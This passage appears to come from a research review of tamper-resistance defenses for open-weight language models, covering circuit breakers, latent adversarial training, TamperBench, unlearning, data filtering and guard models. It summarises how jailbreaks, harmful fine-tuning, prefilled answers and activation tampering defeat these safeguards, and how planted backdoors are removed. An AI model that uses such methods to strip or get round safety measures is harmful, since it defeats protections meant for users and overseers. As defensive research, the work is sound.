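In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) address shallow safety alignment, where a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. They train the model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt.

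The training compares the hidden states of the model being changed, *r*, with those of a frozen copy of the original, *r*₀, on the same text:

*L* = *c*₁ · max(0, cos(*r*₀, *r*)) on harmful text + *c*₂ · |*r*₀ − *r*| on ordinary text

The harmful part of the loss turns the new hidden states until they are at right angles to the old ones and no longer useful for continuing the answer. The maximum with zero stops training from pushing them further. The ordinary part keeps all other hidden states where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful part and ends with the two parts weighted equally.

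When a model already refuses well, including a harmful request in the training text makes its hidden states reflect an impending refusal, so the training has no harmful activity to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful replies.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% and Mistral's from 76.7% to 9.8%. When the researchers started Llama's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, its rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. When they tampered with its internal activity as it ran, the rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argued that the results for another of the nine attacks, which manipulates the numerical form of the input, may be too optimistic.

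The method also helps with assistants that use tools to take actions. The original Llama complied with 58 of 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone a fake lottery win, while the protected version complied with 8. The protected version's score for using tools correctly did not fall.

The whole process took 20 minutes on a single data-center chip, and scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests. On requests taken from real conversations, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%.

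Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with an unchanged model that had a separate probe to stop the reply when it detected harmful activity. The better of two probes let through an average of 6.8% of attacks on Llama, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers in the same tests. For a self-hosted model, the difference is larger than those figures suggest because the owner can delete the probe.

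"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" did not test whether circuit breakers survive fine-tuning, and the table in the discussion of TAR suggests that they don't. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded more often against the version with circuit breakers (84.8%) than against the ordinary model (72.5%). Six researchers worked on both papers, so the test is unlikely to have been biased against circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are therefore a reasonable way to protect a model that its owner does not modify, including against a stranger's prompts, but there is little reason to expect them to stop an owner who retrains it.

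### Latent adversarial training: practicing under pressure

Developers have long taught models to resist jailbreaks by training them on jailbreak prompts. Finding those prompts is slow, and the model may learn to resist only the kinds it has seen. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) interfere with the model's hidden states during training instead of searching for prompts.

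Think of the model as two parts, where *f* turns a request *x* into hidden states and *g* turns those into an answer. A simulated attacker adds a disturbance δ, limited in size, and chooses it to make a harmful answer as likely as possible:

choose δ to minimize *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), harmful answer)

The training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the disturbance:

choose the weights to minimize *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), refusal)

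The researchers disturbed four layers at once and mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. To protect against jailbreaks, they combined this with a similar method that disturbs the model's input.

Attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer originally worked 48.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Extra refusal training alone reduced this to 13.5%, and the combined method reduced it to 6.8%. The most successful of the other five kinds of attack worked 3.3% of the time. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The combined method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, but over 700 times less than an earlier method that searches for jailbreak prompts. Every run finished in under 12 hours on one chip.

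The method also removed backdoors, which could help an owner who has downloaded a stranger's modified copy. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained five models in which another team had planted backdoors. The retraining did not use the secret phrases that trigger the backdoors, and a separate model scored the replies for safety. For one of the five, the score with the phrase present was −12.9 before retraining, −8.7 after ordinary retraining and 2.7 after retraining with disturbances. Unlike the other uses of these methods, this one works after release, because the owner wants the backdoor gone.

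The evidence on tampering is less encouraging. The researchers used several methods to remove knowledge of biology and hacking from models, then tried to restore it by training on only two examples for up to 20 rounds. This closed 74.7% of the gap between the altered and original models without the disturbances, and 59.9% with them. All the models had fewer than ten billion weights.

### Comparing the results

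These methods can't be reliably ranked by their published figures because the teams ran different tests. Huang and colleagues hid harmful examples in harmless data, Wang and colleagues mostly used harmful data alone, and Zou and colleagues did not retrain their models. The teams also measured harm differently. SEAM's 5.5% is the average output of a classifier, while Booster's 8.3% is the share of answers that another classifier marked as unsafe.

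Hossain and colleagues see this as a problem for the whole field. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses in the past several years, each tested with its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Their benchmark, TamperBench, tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

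## How defenses against tampering perform in independent tests

Researchers who develop a defense usually also choose the attacks used to test it, and they tend to try only a few settings for each attack. An attacker who has the weights can try forty settings and keep the best result, so a fair test has to do the same.

The test also needs a limit on how much of the model's ability the attack may destroy. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without such a limit, its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, fell from 59% to 18%. That model would agree to help with a fraud, but its help might not be much use. People other than the defense's inventors should run the test, because a mistake in the inventors' software can affect both the defense and the attacks on it.

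### Repeating the inventors' own tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) overturned two published results by changing very little. One concerned RepNoise, which trains a model so that its hidden states on harmful questions resemble random noise. Its inventors reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

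Qi and colleagues ran the same attack with the inventors' model, software and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original software always read in the same order. They ran the attack five times at each learning rate. At two of these rates, the most harmful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same training.

Qi and colleagues also tested TAR. Its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on dangerous biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The dispute led Tamirisa and colleagues to narrow their claim from thousands of updates to hundreds. They still describe TAR as the first method to prove robust under the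 attacks they considered, which overstates the result because their own LoRA attacks restored most of the dangerous knowledge.

Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few updates were extremely large and probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. Starting training more gradually, as many people already do, mostly avoided this. Training on harmless biology texts could also restore much of the model's score on the dangerous questions.

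They then measured abilities that the inventors had not tested:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | The same model with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school math | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 18.8% |

TAR did more damage to the model than the moderate amount shown in the top row. The protected model could barely do arithmetic problems, often gave garbled replies to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and answered harmful requests on other subjects more often.

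Qi and colleagues point to burglary safe ratings as a model for better claims. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It specifies the tools and the time, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe is unbreakable.

### TamperBench

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, tests 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five of them are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released with defenses already added, including TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training.

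Two of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless passages from books. Six fine-tune it on harmful questions and answers; one of these translates them into French, and three combine them with a set phrase or framing. The ninth manipulates the numerical form of the input instead of changing the weights.

For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers ran 40 trials, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of updates (up to 1,024). They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its starting score on MMLU-Pro and kept the most harmful of the rest. They ran the ninth attack at only one setting because it took seven to eight times as much computation, so its fairly mild results for the larger models may understate the danger.

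A language model judge scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and usefully the model answered harmful requests. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack, which used a special framing, averaged 0.84 across all models, but ordinary LoRA training on harmful answers averaged 0.81, so an attacker loses little by using the simplest method.

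The defended models did only slightly better:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Worst harmfulness score | Harmful requests refused after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 10% | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | roughly 10% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | about 18% |

CRL (contrastive representation learning) is a successor to circuit breakers. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before anyone attacked it. Part of that loss occurred because the model didn't follow instructions, and 22% of its replies gave no answer letter. The model still scored only 24% under a more lenient grader that accepted answers without the letter.

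The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so it does not count this loss. A developer therefore has to consider the harmfulness score and the starting ability together. TAR's measured benefit also depends on which judge grades the replies. A second automatic judge gave the TAR model an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, a much larger benefit than under the first judge.

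Because released models might not represent each method at its best, the researchers also built seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models. With Booster, CRL and two others, the two chat models' average harmfulness scores after malicious tampering were within 0.04 of the undefended average. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model but did not lower it on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models' harmfulness scores after tampering still averaged at least 0.70.

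Some of these failures may come from how the researchers rebuilt the defenses. The loss of ability seen with CTRL also appeared when they trained on the same data without CTRL, which suggests that the data or settings were at fault. But for RSN-Tune, one of the seven, they found no benefit even with the inventors' own software.

The benchmark is not fully independent either. Two of its authors helped invent CRL, and another worked on latent adversarial training. In February 2026, an early summary by Hossain and colleagues called CRL, under the name Triplet, a leading defense. The version they presented in August drops that claim and reports that, under malicious tampering, models with CRL do about as badly as models with no defense. Because the authors published this poor result, bias toward CRL is not much of a worry.

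### Does size help?

Larger models were no harder to tamper with than smaller ones. In smaller trials with 30 settings, LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93. The eight-billion-parameter models from the same families reached 0.81 and 0.83, respectively. With the special framing that worked best overall, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.89.

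Very small models scored lower, mainly because they gave worse answers. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen model without chat training averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the largest of that type, though the two refused about equally often. Any measure that scores models on how useful their answers to harmful requests are can therefore make an incompetent model look safe.

Hossain and colleagues list two limits. They tested defenses that make a model refuse, not defenses that keep it from having dangerous knowledge, and they did little work on models above eight billion weights. None of the larger models they tested had defenses. The University of Waterloo's press statement on the benchmark, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, is a little misleading in calling all 21 models "leading", because most are small enough to run on a laptop. The results are therefore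 more relevant to local assistants than to the most capable open-weight models.

### Would a defense help a careless owner?

Booster is designed for training data that contains a few harmful examples, but TamperBench's main attacks use only harmful data. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. They found the attack's most damaging settings on each undefended model, tuned the defense against that attack, and then searched again for the strongest attack on the defended model.

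With tuned settings, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. On a Llama 3 model without chat training, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A simplified form of TAR reduced the score on the Llama 3 8B chat model from 0.39 to 0.22. After full-strength LoRA training, the score was 0.82 or higher with every version of both defenses.

The Qwen result suggests that a defense could be worth having for owners who mean no harm. A shop that trains a model on its old emails might include a few abusive ones, and it would probably stop after a short run. It also won't think to add refusals to the data or repair the model afterwards, so protection already in the weights may be the only protection it has. Qi and colleagues likewise count protection against harmless retraining as progress, provided the defense's developers claim no more than that.

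But the experiment doesn't quite test this case, because its data always included some harmful examples, and harmless data alone can weaken refusals. The closest evidence in TamperBench comes from harmless fine-tuning on books, an unusual kind of training data. CRL provided a modest benefit there, averaging 0.26 for harmfulness after the fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

The protection also makes the model less capable for honest owners. Booster lowered the Llama 3 8B chat model's MMLU-Pro score by eight percentage points with tuned settings and by 14 with the default settings. A developer would have to show that the defense works on ordinary instruction data, and with a smaller loss of ability, before it made sense to build it into every copy.

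### When the attacker keeps training

An attacker can also train for longer than a defense's inventors did. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether six defenses, including Booster, survive this. They applied each defense to four models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, making 72 runs. Each run went through the data three times, for 3,375 updates in all, and they measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each.

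All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start. The smallest increase in harmfulness score was negligible (0.022), but the average was 0.372. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. These scores are lower than TamperBench's partly because the two teams used different judges and different harmful requests, so scores can be compared only within each study.

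Tampering sometimes made a model more capable as well as more harmful. When Llama 2 7B was protected by the Vaccine defense, tampering raised its harmfulness score from 0.013 to 0.393 and its score on ability tests from 45.1% to 53.7%.

One defense, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr 7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly. However, the protected Zephyr began with an ability score of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the original, and harmfulness reached 0.363 on Qwen3-8B with the same defense. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting and could not say whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under even longer training.

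Their explanation is that each method protects only against the attacker its inventors had in mind. They surveyed 15 defenses and found four approaches. Some defenses guard against small changes to the model, others guard against a short simulated attack, and others scramble the internal features that the model uses for harmful answers when the defense is applied. The rest tie harmful learning to a loss of ordinary ability. Enough training updates move the model outside the region where that protection applies. This explanation fits most of their results, but they tested only six of the 15 defenses, not including TAR or SEAM.

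Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples or updates, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred updates at most. Most methods for removing knowledge or training models to refuse fail within dozens of updates. Several hundred is consistent with TAR's corrected claim and is probably a fairly good estimate of the best protection available.

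Even having to run thousands of training updates is a small obstacle for a motivated attacker. Casper and colleagues note that this may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting good training data could take more effort than the training itself, but they say it is unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.

A count of training updates may not measure a stable property of the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that someone can rewrite a model's weights so that the model gives exactly the same answers but learns at a different speed. In principle, an attacker could therefore make a slow-learning model learn faster before starting to train it.

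Kuo and colleagues found that attackers could also weaken these defenses without any training, raising defended models' compliance with harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Putting safety and ability into one score

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack can't distinguish a defense that fails after 50 updates from one that fails after 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure safety and capability every 100 updates and combine them:

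score = ∫ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *T*

Here *t* is the number of updates so far and *T* is the total number in the attack, 500 in their tests. Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them means a model scores well only if it is both safe and capable.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's score is evidently the average of safety times capability during the attack. Their formula takes the area under a curve, which would be 150 for a height of 0.3 over 500 updates. The published scores run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they evidently scaled the length of the attack to 1. They do not adjust capability for each model's starting level, which can produce odd rankings.

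Take two invented models, one heavily protected and one lightly protected, measured at three points:

| Updates | Safety × capability, heavily protected | Safety × capability, lightly protected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.300 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.490 |
| 250 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.300 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.350 |
| 500 | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.280 | 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245 |

The area is the average of the two intervals' values, each of which is the average of the products at the interval's two ends. The heavily protected model scores (0.300 + 0.290) ÷ 2 = 0.295, and the lightly protected one scores (0.420 + 0.298) ÷ 2 = 0.359. The heavily protected model scores lower because it was less capable throughout, even though the attack barely changed its safety and halved the other model's.

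Dividing each model's capability by its starting value would hide the damage a defense does before the attack begins, which for TAR was most of the damage. It would also reverse the order, to 0.74 and 0.51. Anyone choosing a model needs to see the two curves separately.

The published ranking has the same problem. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, came first among 11 models with 0.358, although it has no special defense against tampering. Its score partly reflects its initial knowledge of biology. A model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. That 0.005 difference is too small to mean much, because changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The comparison is also inexact because the defended model was built from the older Llama 3.

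TAR came last with 0.145, averaging 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. Random guessing on the four-option biology questions would give a safety score of about 0.75, so TAR got fewer answers right than guessing would. The most likely reason is that it often failed to give a valid answer, as in TamperBench, and the scoring counted each failure as safe.

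## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Most of the defenses described so far try to stop a model from using knowledge it already has, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still get the answer. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb and so would be of little help with one even if it never refused. The owner can still teach the model the missing facts, but a few examples of compliance, which are enough to undo refusals, would not supply them.

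### How data filtering works

Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The main public test on a language model comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post. They wanted a model that knew little of the biology behind biological weapons. As a safe stand-in, they used a public exam on related but harmless knowledge, along with a collection of scientific papers on the same topics. They worked in four steps:

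1. Screen every document for keywords. A language model listed technical terms from about 15,000 of the worrying papers, and the team kept 6,178 of them. A plain text search then flagged any document containing at least two. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
2. Check the flagged documents. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, estimated whether each one really dealt with the dangerous topics or only shared their vocabulary.
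3. Train models from scratch on what remained. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the unfiltered data, for comparison.
4. Test what each model knew about the dangerous topics and about everything else.

Filtering added at most 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model, and took about a day and a half on 80 data-center chips. That is little extra work for a developer who is training a model anyway. A company that starts from someone else's finished model can't use the method, because the knowledge is already in it. The contract that covered the project's training runs was $476,000.

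### What the filtered models knew

A model could beat chance on the exam without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models correctly answered 405 of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also ran a version that hid the options and measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

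The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text.

| Training data | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
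|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden and somewhat better when they were shown, perhaps because the models could still rule out implausible answers. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes models smarter. The team also tested the models on ordinary high-school and college biology, and describes filtering's effects on general abilities as minor.

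The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each one on the 24,453 papers in the collection, including papers that the exam questions came from. They ran the attack for 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens, twice with LoRA and twice updating all the weights. The filtered models improved, but EleutherAI reports that they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. A model protected by circuit breakers returned to the unfiltered level after only a little of this training. According to the best-supported figure, defenses added after training withstand several hundred updates.

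Ten thousand updates is still a small amount of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50. Its conclusion that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100 is slightly too strong, because the attack it priced did not fully succeed.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power wouldn't stop an attacker, but argue that a lack of data might. The exam's makers spent over $200,000 compiling it and its papers. An attacker would probably spend less, because that figure includes the cost of writing questions and covering other subjects, and the biology papers came from a public database. But documents that contain real weapons knowledge may be much harder to get.

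The result is more encouraging for careless owners. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not raise their scores on dangerous biology. A shop that trains a filtered model on its old emails could still weaken the model's refusals, but the emails would not teach it virology.

### Later tests and current practice

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A news story about farming may contain one sentence on disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. The largest model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained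 with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The figure for document filtering was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, found the same trend in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and the models are small enough to share and modify easily.

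However, the protection was cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, at a cost of about $15 for a model with 650 million weights and at most $80 for one with three billion. The cost rises with size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant sequences are public, so a shortage of data wouldn't slow an attacker here as it might elsewhere. Scale, an AI company that ran a similar test with several universities, also reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models.

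Language model developers say little about their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned it, but none had said exactly what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and lists filters for individual harms as future work. A review by Casper and colleagues cites a study in which OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that results depend on details of the filter, which outsiders can't check. Their review is generally favorable to filtering, but its first two authors also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*.

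### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Filtering requires training a model from scratch. Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model and trains it to lose particular knowledge. A common method, RMU, changes the model's hidden states on dangerous text until they point in a random direction, while leaving its hidden states on other text unchanged. The model then does badly on the dangerous subject, but mostly because it can no longer use knowledge that is still stored in its weights.

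Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts about viruses, and unlearning leaves them in place but reduces the signal from all of them to a twentieth of its strength. An attacker who trains the model on 20 of the facts restores the shared signal, which brings back the other 980 too. A model that never learned the facts would learn only about 20 from the same training. Real models are messier, but the Wikipedia experiment fits this pattern. Training on the articles taught the filtered models no dangerous biology but quickly restored it in the model with circuit breakers, so that model's weights must still have contained the knowledge.

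Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to retrain each of their largest models to match the unfiltered model. The model trained with medical tokens hidden needed 13 times as much as the unlearned model, and the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much. Yet before retraining, the unlearned model had seemed to know much less about medicine than the other two.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer can do better by suppressing a subject during training. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them to make one update after every 50 ordinary training updates that raised the model's error on medical text instead of lowering it. The table shows their results for models with about one billion weights. The first two columns give the increase in error on exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives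 how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the unfiltered level on medical papers.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

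Unlearning produced the model that did worst on medical questions, but undoing it took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing filtering alone. Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much, and suppression harmed the model's performance on biology less than unlearning did. Even so, one modern data-center chip can process 2.09 million tokens in roughly a minute with a model this small.

These figures are far from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one did, which a model can partly achieve by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions and a model almost seven times as large.

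O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of false statements about dangerous biology, hoping the model would learn those instead. But this often raised its exam scores, possibly because the documents made it more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

Another approach is to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some weights for that knowledge from the start of training. Unlabeled dangerous text still mostly changes the reserved weights, so labeling mistakes should matter less than they do for a filter. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) pursues a related idea. With methods like these, a developer could keep the full model on its own servers for trusted users and release the reduced one for download.

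Knowledge is harder to move once a model has learned it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), deleting the chosen parts still left the rest of the model with 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on the dangerous-biology exam, which a further cleanup had to remove.

### Supplying the knowledge from outside

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing on their own, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breakers made the models fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by the same test.

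The researchers reply that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model. This is a fair answer for their experiment, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. It is less convincing for an assistant that can find forty papers, notice that two of them conflict and work out which method applies. A more capable model would add that kind of help, and the experiment didn't test it.

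General ability creates a similar problem, since a developer can't filter out the ability to reason without ruining the model. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless training data. Maiwald and colleagues found partial evidence that they can. After they fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins, its predictions about viral mutations closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so filtering still made a difference.

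### What useful knowledge is lost

Filters also remove harmless material. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which a doctor might well ask about. A small hospital that runs a local model to keep patient records private could end up with one that is weak on infectious disease, and general test scores wouldn't show it.

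Better filters would reduce this loss, but some of it is unavoidable because the subjects overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, every method that made the model worse at medicine also made it worse at biology. A hospital could make up for part of the loss by giving the model a library of trusted medical texts, since filtered models can use texts they are given.

Useful and dangerous knowledge probably overlap most in hacking. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how an attacker could exploit it, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary code and bug reports. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. A developer could remove collections of ready-made attack tools from the training data, but a model that programs well might work out much of the rest. Few developers would accept a model that programs badly,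 because programming is one of the main uses of these models.

### Shaping behavior from the first stage

With safety pretraining, developers try to influence how a model behaves, as well as what it knows, from the first stage of training. They may, for example, remove toxic text or mark it with special tokens so that the model learns to treat it differently. They hope that behavior learned this early will be harder to remove than refusals added at the end of training.

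So far the evidence is discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights each, which Maini and colleagues had trained, one with toxic and harmful text and one without. After 1,218 updates on harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was also considerably easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that a safety-pretrained model of the same size gave many more harmful answers when the attacker changed its instructions and supplied the start of its reply, or suppressed the internal activity behind its refusals. Neither attack requires training. These models are very small, and larger ones may behave differently.

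O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Instructions for growing a particular virus consist of precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas writing a threatening message takes no special facts. A model trained on little abusive text may also be worse at recognizing abuse.

Ignorance of a whole subject doesn't seem to cause the same difficulty. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters out a subject therefore still has to train the refusals and test them.

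### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering suits dangers that depend on detailed, specialized knowledge few owners need, most clearly biological and chemical weapons. It does little against phishing, harassment or bad advice in a crisis, and nothing to stop a stranger's instructions from taking over an assistant. Nobody has yet shown that filtering can reduce the danger of hacking without making the model worse at programming.

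The main advantage of leaving dangerous knowledge out of a local model is that the protection doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation. Someone who unknowingly downloads an "uncensored" copy of a filtered model gets one that will try to answer anything but still lacks the dangerous facts. Having to find those facts may stop a hostile owner with little skill, but probably not a trained biologist.

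A hostile owner can also pick a different model. With the exam's 405 easy questions removed, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, scored 64.6%, while the filtered models scored about 35%. One developer's filtering therefore achieves little while equally capable unfiltered models are available. Filtering could matter more for future models with abilities that no downloadable model has yet, if every developer at that level filtered its data.

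Those models will be far larger than any in these experiments. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. So far, filtering has removed more dangerous knowledge from larger models, which is a good sign, but Casper and colleagues note that larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses. An English keyword list would miss many dangerous documents in multilingual training data. Filtering probably makes less difference for models small enough to fit on a phone, because they hold little specialized knowledge. Phone makers can still filter without making the built-in assistant much less useful, since few people need advanced virology from it.

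## Filters, integrity checks and updates on the device

Other software on the same device can protect against some of the dangers that data filtering doesn't, by checking the model's inputs and outputs or by verifying that nobody has altered the model. The owner of a laptop running a self-hosted model can switch off all of these checks, while on a locked phone usually only the maker can.

### How a guard model works

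A guard model can check a request before the assistant answers, then check the request and answer together, as a hosted service's filters can. Each check returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with the type of harm. The second check can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. If the guard rejects the request or the answer, the chat program shows a short notice instead of an answer. The guard can also check web pages or email that the assistant reads.

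Most guards are language models themselves and need memory of their own. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, covers guards with 0.5 to 20 billion weights. At four bits per weight, five of them would need roughly this much:

| Guard model | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 0.25 GB |
| Llama Guard 3, small version | 1 billion | 0.5 GB |
| Llama Guard 3, large version | 8 billion | 4 GB |
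| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 6 GB |
| GPTSafeGuard | 20 billion | 10 GB |

On an 8 GB phone with less than 3 GB free, like the one described earlier, the guard and the main model have to share that space, so only the smallest guards fit. A laptop with 32 GB can hold a main model and a guard with eight billion weights each.

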